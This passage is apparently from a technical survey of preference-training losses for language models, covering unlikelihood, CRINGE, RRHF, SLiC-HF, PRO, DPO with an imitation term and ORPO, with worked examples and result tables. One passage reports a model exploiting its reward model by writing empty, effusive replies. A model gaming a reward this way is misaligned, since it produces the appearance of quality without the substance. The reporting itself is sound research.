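If the correct token is known, the SFT term can also direct probability to it. In the example, imitating "Canberra" while penalising "Sydney" with λ at 1 pushes "Canberra" by exactly +1 and "Sydney" by exactly −1, and does not push the other two tokens. According to *Structural Automata for Neural Semantic Parsing* (2026), unlikelihood mostly reinforces SFT in this situation, since SFT already lowers every token except the correct one.

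Developers often know that a token is wrong but not which token should replace it. In *Towards Minimal Targeted Updates of Language Models with Targeted Negative Training*, Zhang, Ranganath and Tafvizi (2024) penalised unwanted tokens in a model's own output and trained the model to imitate the rest. When they used unlikelihood as the penalty, stray "??" marks appeared in 1.1% of outputs on one dataset and 5.4% on another. When they minimised log p instead, repeated words became 17 and 38 times as common on the two datasets.

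Their solution was to remove the unwanted token from the original probabilities, rescale the rest, and train the model towards the result as an exact target. In the example, the target would be 0.5 for "Melbourne", 0.4 for "Canberra" and 0.1 for "the". This changes the model as little as possible, but it preserves the mistake of ranking Melbourne above Canberra.

### Repetition and contradictions

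Welleck and colleagues developed unlikelihood to stop models from repeating themselves. At each position, the token-level version penalises every word that appeared earlier in the passage except the correct next word, so nobody has to label unwanted tokens. In the sequence-level version, the model writes a continuation and the loss penalises tokens that belong to a repeated phrase. The researchers trained a model on Wikipedia articles, then fine-tuned it for only 1,500 updates, about half with the sequence-level penalty and the rest with the original loss.

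| Training | Repeated four-word sequences | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.2% | 25.64 |
| Token-level penalty | 28.3% | 26.91 |
| Sequence-level penalty | 13.7% | 25.42 |
| Both | 5.8% | 26.72 |
| Human text | 0.6% | |

These figures are for greedy decoding. With beam search, which keeps several candidate continuations at once, the two penalties together reduced repetition from 52.3% to 1.3%. Crowdworkers preferred that model's text to the ordinary model's in 82% of comparisons. They also preferred it to text that the ordinary model produced with random sampling or a ban on repeated phrases, but not by statistically significant margins.

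In *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training*, Li, Roller and colleagues (2019) applied the penalty to a harder problem, contradictions in dialogue. They fine-tuned a chat model on pairs of sentences that people had labelled as consistent or contradictory. The loss trained the model to imitate the consistent replies and penalised every token of the contradictory ones.

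Before this training, the model gave a contradiction a higher probability than a neutral reply 82% of the time, probably because contradictions reuse so many words from the sentence they contradict. Afterwards, it gave the neutral reply the higher probability 78% of the time. The perplexity of contradictions rose from 12.5 to 248.9, while that of ordinary dialogue rose only from 11.4 to 11.9. The improvement was smaller on full conversations, where the model gave the neutral reply the higher probability 36.8% of the time before training and 69.8% after.

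"I love running" became much less likely if the speaker had said they disliked running, and more likely if they had said they liked it, so the model had not simply learned to avoid certain words. It could learn this distinction from the penalty because the training data contained similar sentences in contexts where they were correct.

Li and colleagues also penalised common words that the model overused. With a large enough weight on the penalty, these words fell from 49.1% to 39.9% of the model's output, almost exactly the human rate. But the penalty also made the model worse at predicting human text, raising perplexity from 11.4 to 14.4, and its replies overlapped less with human ones.

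### Contrasting a bad token with a likely alternative

Adolphs, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *The Cringe Loss*, tried to control which tokens replace the unwanted ones. At each position in a bad answer, their method takes the model's k most likely tokens other than the bad one and samples one of them according to their probabilities. It then trains the model to score the sampled token higher. If s⁻ is the bad token's score and s⁺ the sampled token's, the loss is

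L_CRINGE = log( 1 + exp(s⁻ − s⁺) ) = log( 1 + p⁻ / p⁺ )

The gradient lowers the bad token's score and raises the sampled token's score by the same amount, p⁻ / (p⁻ + p⁺), and leaves all other scores unchanged. If the method samples "Canberra" as the alternative to "Sydney", the loss is 1.25 and this amount is 0.71. The amount approaches zero as the alternative becomes much more likely than the bad token.

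CRINGE therefore never directly raises a token outside the top k, which should prevent some of the odd replacements that unlikelihood can produce. But like unlikelihood, it has no information about which token is correct. With k at 3, it would sample "Melbourne" half the time. On average, "Melbourne", "Canberra" and "the" would receive 47%, 40% and 13% of the upward push, compared with 50%, 40% and 10% under unlikelihood. The main difference in this example is that CRINGE pushes harder. Adolphs and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on the model being good enough to produce reasonable alternatives.

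CRINGE also repeats the training, hence the "iterative" in its full name, ContRastive Iterative Negative GEneration. After the first round, the model writes new replies to the training prompts, a classifier trained on the original labels marks them as good or bad, and the model trains again on the enlarged dataset. This resembles Quark's loop, except that bad samples receive a penalty instead of a low reward token.

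The researchers fine-tuned a 400-million-parameter chat model to avoid toxic replies to toxic messages and, separately, to avoid contradictions. Classifiers scored the results. DIRECTOR, another method in the comparison, gives the model a second output that rates each possible next token during generation.

| Method | Safe replies | Replies without contradictions |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 59.4% | 79.3% |
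| Unlikelihood | 86.7% | 92.3% |
| DIRECTOR | 95.2% | 94.7% |
| CRINGE, one round | 94.5% | 95.3% |
| CRINGE, repeated | 99.9% | 96.5% |

Unlikelihood got only one round of training, so it is fairest to compare it with CRINGE after one round, and CRINGE was clearly better at avoiding toxicity. The 99.9% is probably too high, because the classifier that scored the safety test had also labelled the model's replies for the second round. But a separate check with the Perspective API also favoured CRINGE. Neither method made ordinary conversation worse, as measured by the overlap between the model's replies and human ones.

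### When the rejected answer is mostly fine

Neither loss can tell which part of a bad answer is bad. "It is Sydney." contains one wrong word, but both methods penalise all four tokens. With the probabilities from the earlier example, the unlikelihood terms are:

| Token | Probability | Penalty | Downward push |
|---|---|---|---|
| It | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.5 |
| is | 0.8 | 1.61 | 0.8 |
| Sydney | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.5 |
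| . | 0.9 | 2.30 | 0.9 |

"Sydney" accounts for only 13% of the total penalty, and the full stop receives the largest share. Harmless tokens are penalised most because the model usually assigns them the highest probabilities.

Training on the chosen answer, "It is Canberra.", only partly offsets the damage. SFT raises the score of "is" with a strength of 0.2, while the penalty lowers it with a strength of 0.8. If both answers carry equal weight, the two effects balance when the probability of "is" reaches 1 / (1 + λ). This probability is 0.5 when λ is 1 and 0.99 when λ is 0.01, so a small λ is much safer. DPO avoids this particular problem because any words the two answers share before they diverge cancel out of its loss.

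This helps explain why unlikelihood works better on some problems than others. With repetition, a program can identify the exact tokens to penalise, and almost any other word is an improvement. Penalising a toxic sentence also lowers the probability of its harmless words, but training on good text raises those probabilities again, and insults rarely appear in good text. In a typical preference pair, the rejected answer may be decent and only slightly worse than the preferred one, and there may be no particular token worth suppressing.

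Earlier results fit this explanation. Unlikelihood helped most with toxicity in Korbak and colleagues' experiments, and it did badly on summaries and dialogue in Liu and colleagues' experiments.

Unlikelihood and CRINGE can still improve general dialogue. Adolphs and colleagues also fine-tuned a 2.7-billion-parameter model on 22,000 conversations in which people had marked each of a chatbot's replies as good or bad. Unlikelihood raised the word overlap with human replies from 14.9 to 17.5, and CRINGE raised it to 17.8. Some of this gain must come from imitating the good replies, and word overlap is a crude measure that can miss awkward writing. But people also judged each reply on its own, so a reply marked bad was more likely to be actually bad than the less preferred reply in a pair.

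Xu, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Some things are more CRINGE than others*, adapted the method to preference pairs by reducing the penalty when the model already prefers the chosen answer. They multiply the whole loss by a gate g:

M = log p(y⁺ | x) − log p(y⁻ | x)

g = σ( (b − M) / τ )

L = g · ( L_SFT + λ L_CRINGE )

M is the chosen answer's lead. The constant b sets the lead at which the gate is half closed, and τ sets how gradually it closes. In the Australian example, M is −0.92, so with b at 0 and τ at 1 the gate is 0.71. Once the chosen answer leads by 3, the gate falls to 0.05 and training concentrates on other pairs. The gate also has its own gradient, which directly widens the lead. The formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, but the code printed in the paper averages it over tokens. Averaging makes the lead much smaller, which matters to a developer copying the published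 settings.

Xu and colleagues trained Llama 7B on 10,000 human preference pairs. For a second round, the model wrote four answers to each of 20,000 new instructions, and a reward model picked the best and worst answer for each instruction. The table shows how often a language model preferred the trained models' answers to those of an older OpenAI model.

| Method | One round | Two rounds |
|---|---|---|
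| CRINGE with good and bad labels | 45.9% | 47.7% |
| DPO | 50.2% | 53.6% |
| Pairwise CRINGE | 52.0% | 54.7% |

SFT alone scored 36.7%, and an existing PPO model scored 48.5%. In the paper's main comparison, pairwise CRINGE leads DPO by 4.5 points, but it was trained for two rounds and DPO for only one. With equal rounds, the lead is between 1 and 2 points.

The gap between the two versions of CRINGE is more informative. Both used the same human judgments, and in the first round they differed only in whether training treated rejected answers as simply bad or as worse than a particular alternative. The pairwise version scored 6.1 points higher. On a repetition task, where the rejected text had a definite fault, the plain version removed the fault just as well. After one round it had reduced repeated three-word sequences from 15.2 per response to 1.2, compared with 1.4 for the pairwise version.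 But its overlap with human text fell slightly below that of the SFT model, while the pairwise version's rose. The best values of λ were only 0.005 to 0.01, as expected if the penalty falls mostly on harmless tokens.

### Penalising only the faulty part

A gate reduces the damage to harmless tokens but doesn't identify which tokens are at fault. The more direct solution is to have someone mark them. *Learning from others' mistakes* (Zhang, Dadkhahi and colleagues, 2024) used translations in which professional translators had marked every error and its severity. Only 11.0% of the tokens in the English-to-German translations and 13.6% in the Chinese-to-English ones belonged to errors.

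Even a marked phrase can contain harmless tokens. If a model wrongly writes "disguise" as the two tokens "dis" and "guise", the mistake is the first one, since "guise" is the natural way to finish the word. The researchers therefore applied the penalty to the probability of the whole marked span:

L_span = −w log( 1 − p_span )

Here p_span is the product of the span's token probabilities, and w reflects the severity of the error. The push on each token is w · p_span (1 − p_t) / (1 − p_span), so it is weakest for tokens that were nearly certain given the ones before. If "dis" has a probability of 0.3 and "guise" 0.99, the pushes with w = 1 are 0.30 and 0.004, compared with 0.30 and 0.99 under ordinary unlikelihood. This method doesn't work for a long unmarked answer, because the probability of the whole text is close to zero and so is the push.

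The researchers added the parts of their method one at a time to a translation model with 602 million parameters. The scores estimate how severe the errors are in English-to-German translation, so lower is better.

| Training | Error score |
|---|---|
| Imitate all translations | 3.573 |
| Leave out the faulty tokens | 3.488 |
| Penalise the faulty spans | 3.325 |
| Also ignore all text after the first error | 2.944 |

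The full method easily beat DPO, which scored 3.792 when trained on pairs built from the same translations. But the penalty contributed only about a quarter of the improvement over SFT. More came from not training the model to imitate text that follows a mistake, although this made no clear difference for Chinese to English. Replacing unlikelihood with direct minimisation of log p worsened the score from 2.944 to 3.477, as the gradients would suggest.

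In another comparison, which also used human reference translations, penalising every token of any translation with an error scored 3.158, almost the same as plain SFT (3.159). Discarding the faulty translations and running SFT on the rest improved the score to 2.950, and the span method improved it further to 2.882.

More recent methods apply the same idea to preference pairs. *Mask-DPO* (2025) checks each sentence for factual errors and ignores correct sentences in rejected answers and incorrect ones in chosen answers. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues asked annotators to mark the passages they disliked and had the model rewrite them one by one. Each rewrite gives a pair of answers that differ mainly in the marked passage, and training on these pairs worked better than training on ordinary comparisons.

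*Negative Self-Distillation* (Pei, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the annotators with the model itself. The model solves a mathematics problem, then writes an instruction that would encourage flawed reasoning about the problem, such as an instruction to be careless. A frozen copy of the model computes the probability of each token in the solution with and without this instruction. The loss penalises only tokens that the instruction makes more likely, in proportion to the increase, and a KL term limits drift. The paper also replaced the usual penalty with 1 / (2 − p), whose effect fades for near-certain tokens, such as punctuation, as well as for improbable ones.

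Average accuracy across seven mathematics benchmarks rose by 2.3 points for a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters, 7.5 points for the 4-billion version and 6.0 points for the 8-billion version. The method used no correct answers in training, but it needed new samples from the model throughout.

It is less clear that the penalty falls on actual mistakes. By the researchers' measure, the average stylistic token still received 2.6 to 3.5 times as much weight as the average task-relevant token. The method also worked about as well when they replaced the careless instruction with irrelevant Wikipedia articles, which have no obvious connection to flawed reasoning.

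## Ranking answers beside the imitation loss: RRHF, SLiC-HF and PRO

Like pairwise CRINGE, three other methods from 2023 train on comparisons between answers. Each adds a term to the SFT loss that grows when the model's probabilities for whole answers don't match people's ranking of those answers.

### Three ways to score a ranking

Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *RRHF* (Rank Responses to align Human Feedback), start with several answers to each prompt and a ranking from people or a reward model. The model in training gives each answer y_i a score p_i, which is the answer's average log-probability per token. Averaging keeps long answers from scoring lower just because they have more tokens. The loss is

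L = Σ max( 0, p_worse − p_better ) − log p(y_best | x)

where the sum runs over every pair of answers and the last term is the SFT loss on the best one. Suppose a prompt has three answers whose scores, from best to worst, are −0.9, −0.7 and −1.2:

| Pair | Worse score minus better score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Best and second | −0.7 + 0.9 = 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Best and third | −1.2 + 0.9 = −0.3 | 0 |
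| Second and third | −1.2 + 0.7 = −0.5 | 0 |

Only the first pair is out of order, so the ranking term is 0.2. Its gradient raises the best answer's score and lowers the second's until the two are equal. The SFT term keeps raising the best answer's score after that. Yuan and colleagues gave the two terms equal weight because weighting the ranking term 10 or 100 times more heavily made early results worse.

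Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF* (Sequence Likelihood Calibration with Human Feedback), use the hinge loss from the earlier Australian example:

L = max( 0, δ − log p(y⁺ | x) + log p(y⁻ | x) ) − λ log p(y_ref | x)

This loss uses total log-probabilities instead of averages, and it reaches zero only when the better answer leads by at least the margin δ, which Zhao and colleagues set to 1. If the answers in the table have ten tokens each, the best answer has a total of −9 and the second-best −7, so the ranking loss for that pair is 1 + 9 − 7 = 3. The text to imitate, y_ref, can be the chosen answer, a human-written answer from the original SFT data, or the best of the model's own samples. The last two options worked about equally well.

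Preference Ranking Optimization (PRO) treats a whole ranking as a series of choices. Song, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment*, number the n answers from best to worst and use the loss

L = −Σ log[ exp(p_k) / ( exp(p_k) + … + exp(p_n) ) ] + λ L_SFT, for k from 1 to n − 1

The first choice is the best answer out of all n, the second is the next best out of those that remain, and so on. With the scores above, the probabilities of the two correct choices are 0.34 and 0.62, and the ranking loss is 1.09 + 0.47 = 1.56. Swapping the first two scores into the correct order lowers the loss only to 1.44. Unlike the hinge losses, this loss never reaches zero, so training keeps widening the score gaps between answers that are already ranked correctly. When a reward model is available, PRO also scales each comparison by the difference in reward, aiming to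 penalise near-ties less. The weight λ is 0.05(n − 1)², which is 0.05 for two answers and 0.8 for five.

| | RRHF | SLiC-HF | PRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | Average log-probability | Total log-probability | Average log-probability |
| Margin | None | 1 | None, but the loss never reaches zero |
| Answers compared at once | Up to six | Two | Two to five |
| Main source of answers | Dataset and starting model | Starting model or dataset | Dataset and other models |

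None of the three needs a reference model in its loss, which avoids a problem with DPO. As Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, DPO's updates weaken once the model ranks a pair better than the reference model did, even if the order is still wrong. Suppose the chosen answer's log-probability is 3 lower than the rejected answer's under the reference model and 1 lower under the model in training. With β at 1, DPO's update has only 12% of its maximum strength, whereas a hinge loss would still update at full strength. But a pure ranking loss does not keep the model near its starting point.

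### Comparisons with PPO

Yuan and colleagues trained Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model, on Anthropic's HH dataset. Each prompt had the dataset's chosen and rejected answers plus four samples from Alpaca. A public reward model ranked the training answers and graded the results. RRHF and PPO both reached an average reward of −1.03, compared with −1.18 for the original Alpaca. RRHF reached −0.96 when they switched to the sampling method they used for PPO. Human raters preferred RRHF and PPO about equally often, in 27% and 25% of comparisons respectively.

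Zhao and colleagues tested SLiC-HF on summaries of Reddit posts, using 64,000 human comparisons of summaries that other models had written. They compared their 770-million-parameter T5 model with published summaries from an earlier 6-billion-parameter PPO model, rather than running PPO themselves. People preferred SLiC-HF in 66% of comparisons when an 11-billion-parameter model that compares summaries in pairs had ranked the training samples. With an ordinary reward model of the same size, the figure was 56%, which was not statistically significant.

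The 66% is impressive for such a small model, but SLiC-HF's summaries were about 12% longer, and with length controlled the two methods did about equally well. SLiC-HF was also trained with a larger judge model than PPO's 6-billion-parameter reward model. Its clearer practical advantage is lower memory use. All the sampling and ranking can happen before training, so the researchers estimate that it needs a quarter of the memory PPO needs for model weights.

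Song and colleagues trained LLaMA 7B on the HH data and graded the results with a different reward model from the one that ranked the training answers. They also tried adding a third answer to each prompt, from either Alpaca or ChatGPT:

| Method | Two dataset answers | With one from Alpaca | With one from ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on the best answer | 48.83 | 57.66 | 63.83 |
| RLHF | 48.93 | 57.28 | 58.65 |
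| RRHF | 52.25 | 55.39 | 63.12 |
| DPO | 52.75 | 59.27 | 64.10 |
| PRO | 55.35 | 58.72 | 67.97 |

PRO beat RLHF in every column, but this RLHF baseline was no better than SFT in the first two columns and worse in the third, so the result is weak evidence about well-tuned PPO. DPO is the more useful comparison, and PRO beat it in two of three cases. The source of the extra answer had a larger effect than the choice of loss. Plain SFT gained 15 points when the best answer could come from ChatGPT, while PRO's largest lead over SFT was 6.5.

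### Answers from the model itself

RRHF's results depended heavily on which answers the model ranked. Yuan and colleagues repeated the Alpaca experiment with several sources:

| Answers used in training | Average reward |
|---|---|
| None (original Alpaca) | −1.18 |
| Two from the dataset | −1.31 |
| Four from Alpaca | −1.08 |
| Both | −1.03 |
| Both, after three rounds of sampling and training | −0.94 |
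| Both, with new samples every 32 updates | 0.34 |
| The same, with a KL penalty | −0.86 |

Training on the dataset alone made Alpaca worse. Using its own samples helped, and repeating the procedure helped further. But the model reached its seemingly good score of 0.34 by exploiting the reward model. It had learned to write friendly, empty replies full of thanks and offers of help, and perplexity rose from about 14 to 64. A KL penalty fixed most of this, but it brought back the reference model that RRHF was meant to avoid.

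Yuan and colleagues describe RRHF as learning from best-of-n sampling, in which a developer draws several answers and keeps the best. When Alpaca trained on both sources, its final reward was close to −0.95, the average reward of the best training answer for each prompt. The comparisons still mattered, because removing the ranking term and keeping only SFT on the best answer lowered the reward from −1.03 to −1.14 in a version with a different sampling method.

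For SLiC-HF, training on a fixed set of human-labelled pairs seemed to work nearly as well as training on the model's own samples. The ranking model preferred the resulting summaries to human-written ones 82.9% of the time, compared with 86.2% when the model trained on its own samples. But with the fixed pairs, summaries kept getting longer throughout training, so Zhao and colleagues had to pick a good checkpoint along the way, using the same ranking model that produced these scores. They suspect this happened because the pairs contained text written by other models, which was too different from the model's own. Training on the model's own samples converged without this problem.

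PRO gained little from the model's own samples. Adding one to each ranking lowered the reward from 55.35 to 54.20 with the original pairs and from 58.72 to 57.44 with Alpaca's answers, and raised it from 67.97 to 68.36 with ChatGPT's. Song and colleagues suggest that this helps only if the model is strong. Another reason may be that they never let a new sample rank first, to avoid overfitting to the reward model. The model could therefore learn to avoid its own answers but not to imitate them, whereas with RRHF it could learn to imitate any sample that ranked first.

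### How both answers can become less likely

The table gives an example of the problem mentioned earlier, in which a model satisfies a ranking loss by making both answers less likely:

| | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Hinge loss (margin 1) | DPO loss (β = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −20 | −19 | 2 | 0.69 |
| After training | −30 | −35 | 0 | 0.44 |

The first two columns are log-probabilities. Both losses improve, yet the chosen answer has become e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times less likely. The lost probability moves to other outputs, and neither loss controls which ones.

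The SFT term penalises this outcome. Lowering the chosen answer from −20 to −30 adds 10λ to the loss and reduces the hinge term by 2, so it increases the total loss when λ is above 0.2. Even with a smaller λ, other solutions have a lower total loss, such as leaving the chosen answer at −20 and lowering the rejected one to −21, which also brings the hinge loss to zero.

Song and colleagues tested PRO without its SFT term. On the original pairs, BLEU, which measures word overlap with the dataset's answers, fell from 21.5 to 9.9, and the reward fell from 55.35 to 53.25. When they also removed the scaling by reward difference, BLEU fell to 5.1 and the reward to 46.17. On the harmlessness prompts, removing the SFT term alone lowered BLEU from 12.1 to 6.9 but raised the reward from 62.96 to 67.20, so a developer watching only the reward would have thought the model was improving.

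The same thing happens with DPO in practice. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that the average log-probability of both chosen and rejected answers fell on test data after DPO. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) calls a fall in the chosen answer's probability "likelihood displacement". It calls the displacement benign if the probability moves to answers that are just as good, such as paraphrases, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones, such as answers with the opposite meaning.

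Researchers have proposed several causes for the fall in chosen answers' probability under DPO. In *Rethinking DPO*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) show that driving the rejected answer's probability to zero minimises the DPO loss whatever the chosen answer's probability, as long as that isn't also zero. In experiments for *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), one update on a single pair raised the chosen answer's probability, but with many pairs, updates for one prompt also changed the probabilities of related answers to other prompts, which could lower those of chosen answers.

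DPO improves models even though it makes good answers less likely. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (Im, Danieli and colleagues, 2026) partly explains this by looking at individual tokens in Llama 3.1 8B. Most tokens' log-probabilities changed by less than 2.5, but the token that fell most in each answer typically fell by about 10. One such token is enough to produce the whole drop in the table above, while the model's predictions for the rest of the answer hardly change.

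### An SFT term added to DPO

RRHF, SLiC-HF and PRO begin with imitation and add a ranking. Other researchers reached almost the same loss by starting with DPO and adding imitation:

L = L_DPO + α L_SFT

Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, used it to teach reasoning to Llama 2 70B Chat. For GSM8K, the school mathematics test, the model wrote 30 solutions to each training problem. The researchers paired solutions that reached the right answer with ones that did not, and trained on up to 60,000 pairs. They averaged the SFT loss over tokens and set α to 1 after trying values from 0.25 to 2. The table shows accuracy after one round, including results for ARC-Challenge (science questions) and MATH (competition problems):

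| Training | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 77.8% | 12.5% |
| SFT on chosen solutions | 65.2% | 79.8% | 16.8% |
| DPO | 61.8% | 82.8% | 12.4% |
| SFT, then DPO | 60.3% | 83.5% | 10.5% |
| DPO with an SFT term | 73.1% | 84.8% | 17.7% |

Running SFT first did not work as well as including it in the loss. On GSM8K, the chosen solutions became less likely during plain DPO and more likely with the SFT term, although the gap between chosen and rejected solutions widened in both cases. SFT alone increased the likelihood of the rejected solutions almost as much as that of the chosen ones. Repeating the procedure with new samples brought GSM8K accuracy to 81.6% after four rounds.

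Meta adopted the term for Llama 3 with a weight of 0.2, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Meta also excluded formatting tokens, such as the one that ends an answer, from the DPO loss. Both answers contain these tokens, and the developers thought that raising and lowering their probability at once was making training unstable. *Atla Selene Mini* (2025), a paper on an 8-billion-parameter model for judging other models' answers, reports a weight of 1 for the same term.

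These weights are hard to compare because some papers sum the SFT loss over the answer's tokens and others average it. At the start of training, DPO raises the chosen answer's log-probability with a strength of β/2, or 0.05 when β is 0.1. Cho and colleagues sum the SFT loss, which adds a strength of α. When α is 1, that is 20 times DPO's strength. Pang and colleagues average the loss, so with the same α, a 200-token answer gets a strength of only 1/200, a tenth of DPO's. A developer who copies a published α without checking whether the loss was summed or averaged could be off by a factor of hundreds.

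The balance also shifts during training, because DPO's gradient shrinks as the model learns to rank the pairs while the SFT term's weight stays the same. *Preference Optimization with Multi-Sample Comparisons* (2024) interprets the combined loss as DPO under a constraint that the chosen answers remain likely enough. Under that interpretation, the SFT term should stop acting once the chosen answers are more likely than the constraint requires, but a fixed α keeps it active.

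### When the SFT term helps and when it hurts

Later tests have given mixed results. Cho and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on UltraFeedback, a dataset of answers from many different models. On IFEval, which checks whether answers obey explicit instructions, adding the SFT term to DPO raised the score from 25.25 to 25.95 for the 0.5-billion-parameter model and from 72.73 to 73.53 for the 7-billion-parameter model. When they trained the smaller model on a separate reasoning dataset, adding the term lowered its GSM8K accuracy from 27.5% to 26.9%. They ran each experiment only once, so differences this small could be noise.

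Im and colleagues also used UltraFeedback, with much worse results. They measured win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for length, and the average change on seven tests of knowledge and reasoning:

| Model | Win rate before training | DPO | DPO with SFT term | Test change, DPO | Test change, DPO with SFT term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 18.2 | 23.7 | 20.1 | −2.8 | +3.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 18.8 | 21.7 | 4.1 | −3.3 | +0.5 |
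| OLMo 7B SFT | 4.5 | 9.0 | 2.7 | −1.6 | −4.9 |

The SFT term helped Mistral and Llama keep their general abilities, but it made all three models' answers less appealing than when they were trained with DPO, and Llama's much less so. Relative to the reference model, Llama's log-probability per token changed in the chosen answer's favour in only 37.7% of UltraFeedback's test pairs, which is worse than guessing. The SFT term may have overwhelmed the preference term. If so, giving it a smaller weight would probably have worked better.

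The starting models probably explain some of the difference between the two studies. Cho and colleagues had already run SFT on the chosen answers, so the extra term taught the models little that was new. Im and colleagues started from models with other fine-tuning. For a well-trained model such as Llama 3.1 Instruct, many of the chosen answers in UltraFeedback may be worse than what it would write itself, even though they are better than the rejected ones. RRHF had shown the same problem in 2023, when training on the HH dataset's own pairs lowered Alpaca's reward. Pang and colleagues avoided it because their chosen solutions came from the model itself and had reached the right answer. They warned that the term might not be necessary for text from other models.

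To stop both answers from becoming less likely, Im and colleagues used a penalty instead of imitation. It penalises any change in the two answers' combined probability, after adjusting for length, so the chosen answer can become more likely only as the rejected one becomes less likely. With this penalty and a length-adjusted DPO loss, Llama's win rate was 25.0 and its average on the other tests rose by 3.0 points.

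The SFT term can also keep training stable. *Reg-DPO* (2025) reports that plain DPO became unstable on a 14-billion-parameter video-generation model and the videos deteriorated. It also reports that with an SFT term whose weight changed during training, training was smooth and the videos were clear throughout.

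## A loss based on the odds ratio: ORPO

Most preference methods start from a model that has already been through SFT. *ORPO* (Hong, Lee and Thorne, 2024) combines SFT and preference training in one stage. Its method, odds ratio preference optimization, trains a pretrained model on preference pairs using the SFT loss plus a small penalty on the rejected answer. It needs no reference model.

The idea came from a pilot study in which the researchers fine-tuned OPT-350M on only the chosen answers in Anthropic's HH dataset and tracked how likely the model was to write the rejected ones. Both kinds of answer became more likely during training, and the rejected answers were sometimes more likely than the chosen ones.

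When a pretrained model learns to write chat replies, almost any chat reply becomes more likely, so this result doesn't mean that SFT taught the model to prefer bad answers. But SFT did little to separate good replies from bad ones. Hong and colleagues concluded that SFT needs an explicit penalty, and that a mild one might be enough. They borrowed the idea from unlikelihood training, but wanted a penalty that works on whole rejected answers and doesn't need a list of unwanted tokens.

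### The loss

Like RRHF and PRO, ORPO averages log-probabilities over an answer's m tokens, so the likelihood P is the geometric mean of the token probabilities:

log P(y | x) = (1/m) Σ log p(y_t | x, y_1 … y_(t−1))

The odds of an answer compare this likelihood with its complement:

odds(y) = P(y | x) / (1 − P(y | x))

The full loss is

L = L_SFT + λ L_OR, where L_OR = −log σ( log( odds(y⁺) / odds(y⁻) ) )

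Suppose the chosen answer has a likelihood of 0.5 and the rejected one 0.4. Their odds are 1 and 0.667, so the odds ratio is 1.5. Since σ(ln 1.5) is 0.6, the preference term is −ln 0.6, or 0.51. The SFT loss, averaged over tokens, is −ln 0.5, or 0.69. With λ at 0.1, the preference term adds only 0.05 to the SFT loss.

The averaging matters more here than in the other two methods. A 100-token answer whose tokens have an average probability of 0.5 has a total probability P of about 10⁻³⁰. When P is that small, 1 − P is almost exactly 1, so the odds are almost equal to the probability. Without averaging, ORPO would in effect use an ordinary probability ratio.

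ORPO is also closely related to PRO. With two answers and no scaling by reward, PRO's ranking loss is −log σ( log( P(y⁺) / P(y⁻) ) ), which is ORPO's preference term with probabilities in place of odds. The two methods also weight their terms differently. For two answers, PRO gives the ranking loss a weight of 1 and the SFT loss 0.05, while ORPO typically gives the SFT loss 1 and the preference term 0.1. If both average the SFT loss over tokens, its weight relative to the preference term is 200 times as large in ORPO as in PRO.

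### The gradient

The derivative of log odds is simple. Because log odds = log P − log(1 − P), a small change in log P changes the log odds by 1 + P / (1 − P), which equals 1 / (1 − P). The derivative of −log σ(z) is −1 / (1 + e^z), and here e^z is the odds ratio, OR. Putting these together gives

∇L_OR = −δ · [ ∇log P(y⁺) / (1 − P(y⁺)) − ∇log P(y⁻) / (1 − P(y⁻)) ], with δ = 1 / (1 + OR)

The factor δ depends on how well the model ranks the pair. It is close to 1 when the rejected answer is much more likely than the chosen one, and close to 0 in the opposite case. Each answer also has its own factor, 1 / (1 − P), which grows with the answer's likelihood P, from 1.1 at P = 0.1 to 10 at P = 0.9.

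Hong and colleagues mistakenly write that this second factor amplifies the gradient when the likelihood is low. Their formula implies the reverse. In the next sentence, they correctly say that the factor speeds up learning on chosen answers as the likelihood increases. The printed gradient also lacks the minus sign at the front. Anyone who coded it by hand from the paper would train the model to favour rejected answers, though most developers let software differentiate the loss.

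The table shows how the factors combine when the rejected answer has a likelihood of 0.4. The last two columns show how strongly the chosen answer's log P is pushed up and the rejected answer's log P is pushed down.

| Likelihood of chosen answer | δ | 1 / (1 − P) for chosen answer | Push up on chosen | Push down on rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.86 | 1.1 | 0.95 | 1.43 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 2.0 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
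| 0.9 | 0.07 | 10.0 | 0.69 | 0.11 |

The two factors nearly cancel for the chosen answer, so the preference term raises that answer's probability with similar strength throughout training. Its effect on the rejected answer weakens once the model ranks the pair correctly.

These numbers still have to be multiplied by λ. In the middle row, with λ at 0.1, the SFT loss pushes the chosen answer up with a strength of 1, and the preference term adds 0.08. The preference term pushes the rejected answer down with a strength of only 0.07. This imbalance protects harmless words better than a strong unlikelihood penalty does. If the two answers are equally long and begin with the same words, those words still become more likely, because the upward push on them is about 16 times as strong as the downward one.

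### Why odds and not probabilities

Hong and colleagues chose the odds ratio because they expected a probability ratio to suppress rejected answers too much. A preference loss keeps pushing until the ratio inside it is large, and an odds ratio becomes large with a smaller gap between the answers. Suppose training continues until the ratio reaches 9, where the preference term is down to 0.11. The rejected answer would then have to fall to the following likelihoods:

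| Likelihood of chosen answer | Rejected answer, probability ratio | Rejected answer, odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.011 | 0.012 |
| 0.5 | 0.056 | 0.100 |
| 0.8 | 0.089 | 0.308 |

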